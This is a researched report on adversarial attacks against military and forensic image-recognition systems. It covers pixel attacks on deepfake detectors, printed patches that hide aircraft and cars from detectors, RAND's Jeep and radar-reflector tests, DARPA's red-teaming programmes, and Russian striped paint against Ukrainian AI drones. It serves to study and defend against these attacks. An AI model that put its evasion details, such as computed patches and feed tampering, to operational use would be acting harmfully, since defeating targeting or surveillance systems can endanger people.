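Forensic detectors are classifiers, so adversarial examples work on them too. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, changed only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change of one brightness step. This cut one detector's score from 0.95 to 0.0005, on a scale where a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. At 0.0005, the detector rated fakes as more genuine than real pictures almost every time. Without access to the detector, they still reduced its score to 0.22.

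A forensic detector is most useful for picking out files that deserve a closer look. It also catches careless forgers who use familiar tools. A result of "no forgery found" means little if the forger used a new generator or tested the fake against the same detector.

### Signed records of origin

Provenance records avoid the arms race over pixels by recording where a file came from. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera that supports it first computes a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. It then signs the hash with a secret key stored inside the camera:

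signature = Sign(secret key, hash(file))

Anyone with the matching public key can recompute the hash and check it against the signature. Pasting a tank into the file changes the hash, and someone without the secret key cannot produce a new valid signature. Editing software can add its own signed entries, so an accurate record also lists later changes such as cropping.

A valid signature proves that a device holding a particular key signed this exact file, but not that the scene was real. Someone can photograph a deepfake on a screen and get a validly signed image. Cameras can also sign images that their makers did not intend them to sign. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service for the Z6III after a user showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could blend in a picture from an unsigned file and sign the result.

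On the open internet, a missing signature does not show that an image is fake, because most cameras do not sign their files and many websites strip the records out. An armed force that owns its cameras can reject every unsigned frame. If each signature also covers the time and a frame number, an intruder cannot replay old footage or insert an extra frame without failing the check. These checks would stop most digital attacks on a feed, including faint pixel changes, inserted frames and generated objects, unless the intruder obtained the key or altered the picture before signing. The system has to check the signature before it shrinks the frame, because shrinking changes the hash.

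Signing image files does not prevent physical attacks. If someone paints the outline of an aircraft on a runway, a drone's camera records the paint accurately and signs the file with a valid signature. The same is true of a printed patch, a projected pedestrian or a sign with instructions on it. The National Academies call strong cyber defence, which includes authenticating sensors, the first line of protection, but warn that an adversary can still use camouflage, concealment and deception.

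### What the GARD programme produced

In 2019 DARPA began a research programme on the attacks that signatures cannot stop, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). It aimed to develop a theory of robustness, defences against broad classes of attack and ways to test them. Its most visible products are testing tools, which DARPA announced for public use in December 2021:

- **Armory**, a test bed by the company Two Six Technologies, runs attacks against defences under repeatable conditions, so that different teams can compare results.
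- **The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox**, a software library that IBM had started before GARD, collects published attacks and defences. GARD paid for its extension.
- **APRICOT**, a collection by the research organisation MITRE, contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places, taken from different distances and angles.
- **Training material** from Google Research teaches developers how to attack their own defences.

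In 2024 DARPA passed results from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. GARD did not deliver the general guarantee in its name, and neither has any other programme. Its tools make it easier for outsiders to test a defence, which addresses the failure that Athalye and colleagues exposed. But Tramèr and colleagues showed that a shared toolbox cannot replace an expert who studies one particular defence. A later DARPA programme, SABER, tests complete battlefield systems instead of models.

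### Which defence addresses which insertion

The table includes remedies from earlier sections, such as random frame sampling and safer resizing. "Signed feed" means the system checks signatures and rejects unsigned frames.

| Insertion | Defences that address it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Faint changes to many pixels | Adversarial training; signed feed | Larger changes; lower ordinary accuracy |
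| Frames inserted in a video | Random frame sampling; signed feed | Very short real events |
| Picture that appears on shrinking | Scaling that uses every pixel | Products that still use older methods |
| Picture under a transparent layer | Blending onto the viewer's background; refusing such files | Viewers with a different background |
| Patch, printed or pasted | Certified masking; signed feed if pasted | Larger or several patches, small objects, video |
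| Patterned clothing or car wrap | Training on similar patterns | New patterns; too large to mask |
| Projected image | A second sensor that measures depth | Systems that act on the camera alone |
| Deepfake or generated object | Signed feed; forensic detector | Unsigned files; new generators |
| Written words | Masking, for a small note; training models to distrust text in the scene | Models that also ignore useful signs |
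| Painted decoy | Combining sensors; retraining on new paint schemes | A signature is no help |

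## Military warnings and tests from the air (2018 to 2026)

When a military perception system mislabels an object, the harm depends on the kind of error. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) note in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* that a false negative can leave a threat unnoticed, because the operator reviews only what the software has detected.

Making a system mislabel an object can do more harm than hiding the object from it. Adhikari and colleagues cite earlier work in which patches made a classifier label a warship as civilian, which would help the ship avoid attack. If a system instead labelled a civilian lorry as a missile launcher, the error could lead to a strike on the people inside, especially if a drone can fire without human approval.

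False alarms take up analysts' time. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 objects a day, of which 800 are real. If the enemy sets out 2,000 decoys and the detector accepts them all, the analysts have 3,000 objects to check, and only 27% are real. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (a 2022 study from the research organisation RAND), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues expect that a flood of false detections would overwhelm the analysts until the armed force had to ignore the system. The force would then lose the correct detections too.

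Policy researchers warned about these weaknesses when most of the evidence still came from digital images and cameras on the ground. In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Marcus Comiter argued that the attacks exploit limitations of the learning methods, so developers cannot fix them the way they fix mistakes in code. Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, estimated that less than 1% of AI funding addressed such vulnerabilities (Strout, 2019, *The 3 major security threats to AI*).

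In the CSET primer *Hacking AI* (2020), Andrew Lohn warned that adopting machine learning brings new vulnerabilities, and that new defences may help only for a short time. He expected more from protecting the whole system than from making the model harder to fool. Lohn also co-wrote the RAND study, which found patches much less threatening in practice. The two positions are compatible, because a system can be hard to fool even when the model inside it is easy to fool.

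### Patches on aircraft in satellite images

The first attacks on aerial images were digital. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) mentions a 2018 study that attacked aerial image classifiers without printing anything. Adhikari and colleagues, a mostly Dutch team that included Ministry of Defence staff, then studied attacks on object detectors. Camouflage nets are hard to spread over something as large as an aeroplane, so the team wanted to know whether a small patch could hide an aeroplane from software.

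The researchers adapted Thys and colleagues' method for hiding people and used it to attack an existing YOLOv2 detector trained on overhead images. Because an aircraft can point in any direction in such images, they rotated the patch at random through 360 degrees while computing it, and the finished patterns were mostly circular. Each took about 30 hours to compute on a consumer graphics card.

The table gives the detector's average precision. As in Thys and colleagues' test, unaltered images score 100% by definition.

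| Patch | Share of the aircraft's box | With random noise | With the computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 4% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 1% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 4% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The small patch is the best evidence that the pattern matters. Noise of that size lowered the detector's performance by 6 points, while the computed pattern lowered it by 62. With the large patch, about half of the loss came from covering part of the aircraft. A less colourful version of the small patch was much less effective, which is a drawback for anyone who also wants to hide from people. The team never printed a patch, although they expected a printed one to have a similar effect.

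### Printed patches on cars

Du and colleagues printed their patterns and filmed three cars from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. In one layout, a 1.19 by 0.84 metre sheet lay on the car's roof. In the other, three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, lay on the ground around the car, so a driver could park inside the pattern. The team knew everything about the detector, a version of YOLOv3 retrained on overhead pictures of cars.

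They measured how far each patch lowered the detector's objectness score for the car. These are the results for the street below the building. The printed results are for parked cars in sunlight:

| Layout | Random pattern, digital | Computed pattern, digital | Computed pattern, printed: grey car | Computed pattern, printed: white car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet on the roof | 29.0% | 71.2% | 74.9% | 71.5% |
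| Strips around the car | 22.0% | 81.4% | 57.1% | 25.2% |

The strips worked better than the sheet in digital tests but worse when printed. The sheet stays in place on the car's roof, while small placement errors can disturb the precise arrangement of car, ground and pattern that the strips depend on.

Lowering a car's detection score hides the car only if the score falls below the detector's threshold. Suppose a car normally scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5. A 75% drop would leave a score of 0.23, and the detector would miss the car, but it would still detect the car after a 25% drop, which leaves 0.68.

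In the car park, roof sheets printed with the computed pattern lowered the scores of the blue, grey and white cars by 79.2%, 49.1% and 25.4%. In the digital test of the same car park, a random pattern lowered scores by 51.3% on average. The two measures are not exactly alike, but for the grey and white cars the computed pattern may have done no more than any other sheet of that size. The printed test had no control that would have settled the question, such as the same cars filmed with random sheets on their roofs.

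In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026), of Incheon National University in South Korea, describe printing patches and filming cars. But all eleven of their physical scores and both frame totals match those of Du and colleagues, whom they cite in their results table. The two papers therefore provide results from only one physical test.

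In Woo and Lee's new digital tests, the better layout depends on the measure. The strips again lowered the objectness score more than the roof sheet did, by 85.5% against 72.6%. But mean average precision, which measures whether the detector finds the cars, fell from 56.2 to 6.0 with the sheet and to 7.5 with the strips, so by this measure the sheet was slightly better even in digital tests.

The same problem affects another conclusion both teams reached, that simulating rain, fog and snow while computing a patch did not make it more effective. The objectness scores support this, but in Woo and Lee's results, the patches computed with simulated weather lowered average precision the most in all three layouts they tried.

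### Patches that give the vehicle away

A patch that hides a vehicle from one detector may be easy for another detector to find. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) pasted ten existing patches into satellite images, including some by Thys and colleagues and by Adhikari and colleagues, and trained a detector to find them. The detector scored 0.999 on a 0-to-1 scale that penalizes both misses and false alarms. An armed force could run such a patch detector alongside its ordinary one.

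Van Etten then tried to design patches that would escape both. He made 24, most of them partly transparent, and pasted them onto buses, cars, lorries and vans in drone images. The vehicle detector's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.38. But a detector trained on ten of the patches found patches with an average score of 0.68, 24% higher than the vehicle detector's original score. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were also easier to find.

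Two black-and-white patches were exceptions. One cut the vehicle score to 0.25, the lowest of all 24, while the patch detector scored only 0.13 on it. Van Etten suspects both looked too different from the training patches. Like adversarial training, a patch detector therefore works best against attacks similar to those its developers expected. All of these tests were digital, so they did not measure how easily a detector would find a worn or dirty print.

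More recently, researchers have tried to make the pattern less conspicuous. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) builds patterns from flat patches of colour, each surrounding one of a set of points, and limits the colours to a preset palette. The patterns look more like ordinary military camouflage, and the paper proposes that armed forces use them to test their own detectors.

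### RAND's tests of what an enemy could do

The RAND team wanted to know whether an enemy could use such attacks in the field. In their scenario, American forces use cameras, radar and intercepted signals to look for a valuable object that the enemy is trying to keep hidden. AI searches all three sources, and people review what it finds.

The team first measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. They trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method.

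| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would be 10% accurate, so every version of the attack left the classifier almost useless. When the attackers also had to work from blurred training pictures, accuracy rose only to 20%. The RAND team advises armed forces to keep their models and training data secret, but acknowledges that knowing these details gave the attacker only a minor advantage in this experiment. The team also warns that the pictures in CIFAR-10 are very alike, which may have helped attackers build a good substitute model. Liu and colleagues found that attacks transferred much less well between large classifiers, especially attacks meant to produce one particular wrong label.

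Two defences against this attack had serious drawbacks. The first was to split the training data, build several models and replace the one in use if its weights leaked. Each model was weaker because it had only a third of the data. These models scored 10% to 12% under an attack by someone who knew nothing about them, compared with 18% for a model trained on all the data. The second was to shuffle the pixels in a secret order before classification. This made the attacks much less effective but reduced accuracy by 20% when there was no attack.

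### The Jeep and the 100-foot limit

For the field test, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with open desert and dense vegetation while a professional photographer filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. The team used Lee and Kolter's method to compute patches against three detectors, each trained on a different collection of overhead images, and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of all three. When the patches were pasted into images from the same collections, detection rates fell to nearly zero.

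At about 100 feet, the printed patches made the detectors treat the Jeep as two objects. Above that height, the camera could no longer distinguish the patterns clearly, and the patches stopped working.

The study gives no detection rates for the filmed test, so how sharply the effect declined is unclear. The physical test also differed from the digital one in more than height. None of the three detectors had a "Jeep" class, two were not designed for desert scenes, and one often labeled the Jeep a building even without a patch, though all three located it in most frames.

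Du and colleagues' patches lowered scores at 40 and 60 metres (about 130 and 200 feet), so 100 feet is not a general limit. The pattern has to cover enough pixels for the camera to record it, and how many it covers depends on the height, the lens, the resolution and the size of the patch.

This matters for the study's best-known conclusion, that an enemy might have to print or paint patches at least as large as football fields. With the same camera, a patch must be 250 times as wide to look the same size from 25,000 feet as from 100, so a one-metre sheet would have to be 250 metres wide. But a surveillance aircraft at that height can carry a longer lens, and a lens that makes a vehicle look as large as it did from 100 feet magnifies a sheet on the roof by the same factor.

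The team's argument is therefore strongest when the vehicle is only a few pixels wide in the image. Its outline may still be detectable after the pattern on its roof has blurred away. To exploit this, the team recommends training detectors to recognise targets at the smallest possible size.

### Reflectors and radar

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from radar echoes collected along an aircraft's or satellite's path. It works at night and through vegetation, but people need special training to read the images, so using AI to read them is attractive. A printed pattern does not affect the image, so an enemy has to change the echoes instead, for example with a corner reflector. This is a cheap metal object with three faces that sends the signal straight back and appears as a bright spot.

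The RAND team simulated reflectors one foot wide and added them to radar images of military vehicles. The detector's mean average precision was 57% without reflectors and 32% with one in the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors scattered at random made no difference. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, its score rose to 56%.

That recovery is for a small reflector in a known position. The team did not test larger reflectors but expects they could cover a vehicle completely. But a cluster of bright spots would attract attention and might lead the other side to send a camera. An enemy could transmit false echoes instead, which might fool people as well as software. The study concludes that adding AI does not make radar easier to fool in any way an enemy could exploit in the field, except through digital attacks.

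The team also found with intercepted speech that crude methods can take fewer resources and work better than sophisticated ones. A speaker-identification system was right 82% of the time on clean recordings and 70% on recordings with a computed disturbance, but only 32% when the team lowered the recording's sampling rate.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

The RAND study also argues that an imperfect patch cannot hide a moving vehicle for long. Suppose a patch fools the detector in 99% of frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector will still find the vehicle once in every

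100 / 30 ≈ 3.3 seconds

on average. The team considers this enough for a well-designed program to follow the vehicle.

A note to the study states the assumption behind this figure, which is that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. If they are also independent, the chance that the detector misses the vehicle in all 300 frames of a ten-second clip is

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

But neighbouring frames show nearly the same vehicle from nearly the same angle in the same light. If those conditions decide the outcome for ten seconds at a time, the same 99% success rate could mean 99 clips with no detections and one clip with the vehicle detected in all 300 frames. Du and colleagues' results suggest that errors do have shared causes, such as the car and the lighting, which can stay the same for many frames. The success of their roof patches varied with the car, and the same sheet lowered the parked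 white car's score by 71.5% in sunlight and 80.3% in shade.

Even if the detections were evenly spread, linking them would be difficult. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 46 metres in 3.3 seconds. On an empty desert road, a program could reasonably assume that two detections 46 metres apart belong to the same vehicle, but in city traffic many vehicles could match. The tracker described earlier for drone surveillance also needs a high score to start a track, so a weak detection might not start one.

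The 99% figure favors the attacker, though, because it is far above anything the printed tests have shown. A vehicle that drives for several minutes also passes through different light and turns at different angles to the camera, which gives the detector new chances to recognize it. The argument is convincing for long observation of a moving vehicle, but weak for a parked one, a brief glimpse or a single satellite image.

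### Combining image scales and sensors

RAND's main advice is to design defenses so that an enemy has to fool several systems at once. For camera images, software can resize each frame to several sizes and run a detector trained for each one. A patch that works at one apparent size will probably fail at others. If the detectors disagree, the system can flag the image for a person to check.

The team did not test this defence. An attacker who expected it could average over sizes when computing the patch, as Athalye and colleagues did with viewing angles. This may not help much, because RAND designed one of its patches to withstand changes of scale, and the team mentions no exception for it when reporting the limit of about 100 feet.

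Different kinds of sensor provide a stronger check. A printed sheet on a roof will not fool radar, and a reflector will not make a tank look like anything else to a camera. But the benefit depends on how the system combines the answers. Suppose a camera, a radar and a radio receiver each detect a vehicle 60% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time, independently of one another. An attack then blinds the camera completely:

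| Rule for reporting a vehicle | Detected before the attack | Detected with the camera blinded | False alarms before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two sensors agree | 65% | 36% | 0.7% |
| Any one sensor is enough | 94% | 84% | 14% |

A majority vote among sensors keeps false alarms low but loses nearly half its detections when one sensor fails. Accepting a detection from any single sensor preserves most of the detections but causes many more false alarms, and an enemy can trigger an alert by fooling only the easiest sensor to fool.

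The RAND team uses a fatal accident to show how a system that combines several sensors can fail without an attacker. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car with a camera, radar and laser scanner killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its label for her at least six times. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The team also notes that two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too.

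They recommend keeping a running record of every object. When a sensor detects something, the system should first match it to an object already in the record by its position and movement, whatever label the new detection carries. An attack that changes a lorry's label from "truck" to "building" and back would then leave its track intact. Small drones may not carry enough sensors for this. According to Bastian, the test drone in DARPA's SABER programme, for example, has an ordinary camera and perhaps a thermal one, but no radar.

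### Decoys and tampering with the feed

RAND's study covers only attempts to hide, so its reassuring findings do not extend to decoys, which can succeed even if they fool the system only briefly. The team left decoys for later work because of limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference. They point out that every decoy also gives the other side an example for retraining its detector, but that helps only after someone has recognised the decoy. Van Etten also left false positives for later, asking whether a simple pattern in an empty field could make a detector report a full car park.

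The team also excluded tampering with the video feed. An enemy would have to break into the network to alter the pixels, and could then launch more destructive attacks. The team therefore assumed that the enemy must change the physical scene.

But a less destructive attack can be more useful to an intruder. Operators know at once when a surveillance network shuts down, and they can switch to another source. If the intruder instead removes one convoy from the images each night, the operators may keep trusting the system for weeks and send their forces to the wrong place. The study acknowledges that an intruder could "subtly manipulate data" and remain in the network.

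In its advice on responding to attacks, RAND compares AI with radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment and the advantage went to whoever noticed and adapted faster. RAND expects retraining to be quick once someone has discovered an attack, but discovery may depend on luck and spot checks, particularly when the attack hides objects from the system. An attack that nobody notices can therefore be more useful than one that does greater damage but lasts only a day.

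Unless people are watching the same feed, an intruder might find it simpler to replace the frames with older footage or delete the detector's reports than to use an adversarial pixel pattern. Signing and numbering the frames would expose the old footage but not the deleted reports. Feed security therefore matters for more reasons than adversarial examples.

### DARPA's SABER programme

RAND tested its own vehicle against detectors trained on public or in-house images, and Du and colleagues tested three cars. Neither experiment involved a system in military service. DARPA's *SABER* page concludes that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown" because nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational conditions and the Pentagon has little ability to test for them. The lack of demonstrated attacks is therefore weak evidence that military systems are safe.

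SABER is meant to build a red team, a group permitted to attack a system as an enemy would. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most earlier demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model.

The programme lasts 24 months. After four months of planning, the red team spends nine months on a self-driving ground vehicle and another nine on a drone, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. Each part has four experiments. For the ground vehicle, the red team tries to reduce its average speed across rough terrain, and for the drone, to make it fail a reconnaissance or strike mission. Bastian gives this formula for the red team's effectiveness:

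R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, adjusted to a common scale, and the weights θ add to 1. Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 5 metres a second to 2, so P is 0.4, and that T is 0.5 and C is 0.3. With equal weights, R is 2.5. If the attack instead slows the vehicle to 1 metre a second, P falls to 0.2 and R rises to 3, the 20% improvement that the programme requires by the third experiment. R also rises if the team prepares the same attack faster or more cheaply, so a higher R does not always mean more damage to the vehicle.

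SABER covers several questions that RAND left open. Bastian's briefing includes decoys as well as camouflage, and lists corruption of the sensor feed among the points of attack. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team has to gain its own access, for example by hacking a sensor or placing a patch in the scene. It will also work with different amounts of information about the target and test how easily the other side notices an attack. Attacks on systems with several sensors will have to account for all of them.

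The programme excludes large language models and other generative AI, so it will not show whether written signs can hijack a military vision-language model. It also does not develop defences, though the red team will report its findings to the systems' developers.

Outsiders may learn little from the tests, because participants need a secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication. No results appear to be public yet. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced in May that it had won a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in the field tests. If the programme's two years began around the same time as the contract, the drone tests would not start until the middle of 2027.

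## Painted trucks, tyres and decoys in the war in Ukraine (2023 to 2026)

Since 2023 Russian forces have put tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks, apparently to mislead Ukrainian weapons that recognise targets by their appearance. Photographs show both measures, but the explanations of their purpose come mostly from analysts, bloggers and people working for one side. Nobody has published figures on how often either measure made a Ukrainian weapon fail.

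### Tyres on bombers

The tyres first appeared around August 2023. A satellite image from 28 August shows them covering the wings and the middle of the fuselage of a Tu-95MS bomber at Engels air base, according to *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* from the defence news site TWZ. TWZ was the first to suggest that the tyres were meant to confuse cruise missiles and drones that find their targets by image matching. Around the same time, Russia also added new shading to its warships in Crimea to break up their silhouettes.

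In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, mentioned the tyres while discussing AI models and their data. She said that with tyres on the wings, many computer vision models "have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". TWZ took this as confirmation of its theory, but the quoted remark does not confirm it. Moore described a weakness in models that recognise planes, which work differently from the image matching TWZ had in mind. She named no weapon and gave no failure rate.

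An image-matching weapon carries a reference picture of its target. In flight, its software slides that picture across the camera's view and calculates how well the two agree at each position. A common measure is the correlation:

score = Σ(I − Ī)(T − T̄) / √( Σ(I − Ī)² · Σ(T − T̄)² )

T is the brightness of a pixel in the reference picture, I is the brightness of the matching pixel in the camera's view, and the bars mark averages. A perfect match scores 1. A dull day doesn't lower the score if it darkens every pixel in proportion, but tyres do because they change only some pixels. Suppose five pixels across a pale wing and the dark ground on either side have brightnesses of 50, 200, 200, 200 and 50 in the reference picture. A tyre that darkens the middle pixel to 60 lowers the score to 0.70, which is too low for a match if the weapon's threshold is 0.8.

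A trained detector learns from many labelled examples rather than a single reference picture, so it can recognise aircraft from new angles and in any paint scheme common among those examples, but perhaps not with tyres covering their wings. A recent satellite photograph that shows the tyres can replace an old reference picture, at least until the ground crew moves them. A detector needs retraining instead, but it may then recognise a bomber however the crew arranges the tyres.

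### Stripes, swirls and the Hornet

The painted trucks appeared at the end of May 2026. On 30 May the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported a KAMAZ truck with black and white stripes, according to Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. By 1 June TWZ had also found pictures of painted Ural trucks and of a second pattern with leaf-like swirls. Both patterns extended over the wheels and tyres.

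Russian bloggers and news sites have offered unofficial explanations for the paint. One blogger called it "an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones", according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article. The Russian site www1.ru reported in *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) that the paint on the KAMAZ was meant to counter the optical systems of the Hornet drone specifically.

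The Hornet is a polystyrene attack drone made by the American company Swift Beat, and Ukraine began using it in the spring of 2026. In April the Azov corps was using Hornets against Russian supply vehicles around occupied Donetsk, as Khomenko reported in *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO–Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics*. By May there were enough of them over the supply roads for one Hornet to film another, according to Euromaidan Press' *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* (2026). A year earlier, Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War had titled her survey of both sides' AI drones *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

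RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, gave the Hornet's reported price as $6,000 and described its "choose-and-forget" attack. The operator selects an object, which the software may already have flagged, and the drone dives at it. One operator could therefore supervise several drones.

The paint could interfere with the search, by stopping the software from flagging the truck, or with the dive. A blogger quoted by France 24 suggested the dive, because the Hornet uses AI in the last part of its flight. TWZ thought the search was more likely, and that seems right. The design of the Hornet's tracker is not public, but if it works from a reference picture, like the trackers on drones that follow a person, then selecting a striped truck puts the stripes in that picture. The bold pattern may even be easier to follow than plain green.

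### Why the paint needs no calculation

Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns which colours, patterns, textures and gradients go with each label. For Russian trucks, forest green paint and the "Z" symbol of the invasion would be obvious features. A striped truck lacks some of these features, so it is out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data.

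An adversarial patch adds something that counts against the correct label. The invented figures below show the difference by treating a detector as a simple sum of evidence for "truck", which a function turns into a score between 0 and 1. A real network does not keep its evidence in separate rows.

| Evidence for "truck" | Plain truck | Striped truck | Plain truck with computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
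| Outline | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Colour | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Road around it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patch | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Fixed offset | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Score, 1 / (1 + e^(−total)) | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

A detector that reports only objects scoring above 0.6 misses both the striped truck and the one with the patch. The patch designer needed the model, or a good substitute, to find a pattern that contributes −2.5, while the painter only had to guess what the training pictures looked like. But the painter can't choose which wrong label the detector gives or predict how far the score will fall, and against some detectors it may not fall at all.

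In the tests on people and cars described earlier, random patterns disrupted the AI systems much less than computed ones did. But those patterns covered only part of the target, whereas the Russian paint covers nearly the whole truck.

Broad stripes also stay visible from further away than the fine detail of a patch. Suppose a truck is 8 metres long and its stripes are 30 centimetres wide. When the truck is 80 pixels long in the picture, each stripe is three pixels wide and the pattern is clear. When it is 20 pixels long, each stripe is narrower than one pixel, and black and white blur into grey. The truck then looks much like an ordinary grey one, which is probably easier for the detector to recognise.

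The name "dazzle camouflage" comes from the First World War, when the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised bold patterns for ships. A submarine crew had to estimate a ship's speed and heading before firing a torpedo, and the patterns made this harder. Defense Express pointed out that machine vision doesn't rely on those estimates, so any success the patterns had on ships is weak evidence that they protect trucks.

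### Repainting and retraining

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the paint may work better than many people expect, but not for long. People can easily recognise a painted vehicle. The classifier needs retraining on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles, he told RFE/RL, "after which the paint scheme could be changed and the cycle starts again". *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from his research group, the Radionavigation Laboratory, attributes the problem to models' reliance on very specific features.

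A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence innovation agency, similarly said that the Russians were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting. He would not discuss specifics, so it is unclear whether any Ukrainian developer has retrained a detector on striped trucks.

Different units were probably trying different designs, although RFE/RL suggested that the swirled pattern might be the next step in this cycle. TWZ published pictures of both patterns on 1 June, two days after the Defense Express report, which left almost no time for Ukraine to retrain its software and for Russia to respond.

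Repainting one truck is cheap, but Russia would have to repaint many each time Ukraine retrained its detector, which can be copied to every drone. Any drone that films the repainted trucks also collects training images for Ukraine. However, TWZ reports Moore's worry that programmers could spend a lot of time on one pattern and gain little once another appears.

Developers may be able to avoid retraining the detector for each new paint pattern. TWZ notes that they can train such software quickly in a digital environment. If they simulated trucks in thousands of random colour schemes, the detector would learn to rely less on paint and more on shape, so a new pattern should make little difference.

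The drawback is that paint helps to separate military vehicles from civilian ones. Civilians drive KAMAZ trucks too, and RFE/RL reports that military and civilian traffic share the roads where the drones search for targets. For this reason, De Cubber wants military detectors to stay narrow, so that one trained on military buses does not label school buses as military. But narrow training also makes it easy to fool a detector with paint.

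Training a system to recognise the stripes carries another risk. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, warned in the France 24 article that training too aggressively on one pattern could make a system flag similar things, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building.

Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road in a day, 50 of them military. A detector that flags 90% of the military vehicles and 0.5% of the civilian ones produces 45 correct alerts and about 5 false ones. Suppose the Russians then paint their trucks, and the developers retrain the detector until it again flags 90% of them. If it now also flags 3% of civilian vehicles, it produces about 28 false alerts along with the 45 correct ones. An operator may reject most of the false alerts, but each one could lead to an attack on a civilian.

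### Heat, operators and conspicuous paint

Paint does little to hide a truck's heat. According to Marijan, Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones, which detect warm engines and bodies. In the invented example above, if a hot engine added 1.0 to the striped truck's total, the total would rise from 0.2 to 1.2 and the score from 0.55 to 0.77, enough for the detector to report the truck. Nick Reynolds, who studies land warfare at the British think tank RUSI, was less certain. He said the outcome would depend on how the drone combines the images from its two cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature or the Russians add thermal camouflage.

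The operator is a second obstacle. Responding to suggestions that the Hornet can attack entirely by itself, Brave1's spokesman said that a human always authorises a strike. Outsiders can't check this. If he is right, a painted truck is safest when the software fails to flag it and the operator relies on the software. To an operator watching the video, the stripes stand out far more than standard green.

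The stripes also identify the truck as Russian. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like it, so Ukraine could train a drone to look for the pattern, as TWZ observed. In the invented example, retraining might make the stripes count as evidence worth 1.5 instead of as missing evidence. The striped truck's score would then be 0.85, nearly as high as the plain truck's.

Several Russian commentators were sceptical from the start. The blogger Kirill Fedorov thought the paint was useless against a drone flown by a person, according to Charter 97 (2026), a Belarusian news site. The pro-war channel Two Majors joked that it would help only if the KAMAZ were driving in a herd of zebras. The channel said it had shown the truck to the AI services Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, which recognised both the vehicle and the camouflage. These writers support the Russian army and had no obvious reason to belittle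 its efforts. But the services run large models in data centres, so the test is weak evidence of how well a small detector would recognise a distant truck through a drone's camera.

Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands Ukraine's 422nd drone regiment, said his crews would hit "zebras, ostriches or rhinos" alike and that the paint would not stop them from destroying the trucks. His remarks, quoted in ta3's Slovak television report *„Zebry“ na fronte* (2026), include no figures, and he had reason to play down a Russian countermeasure.

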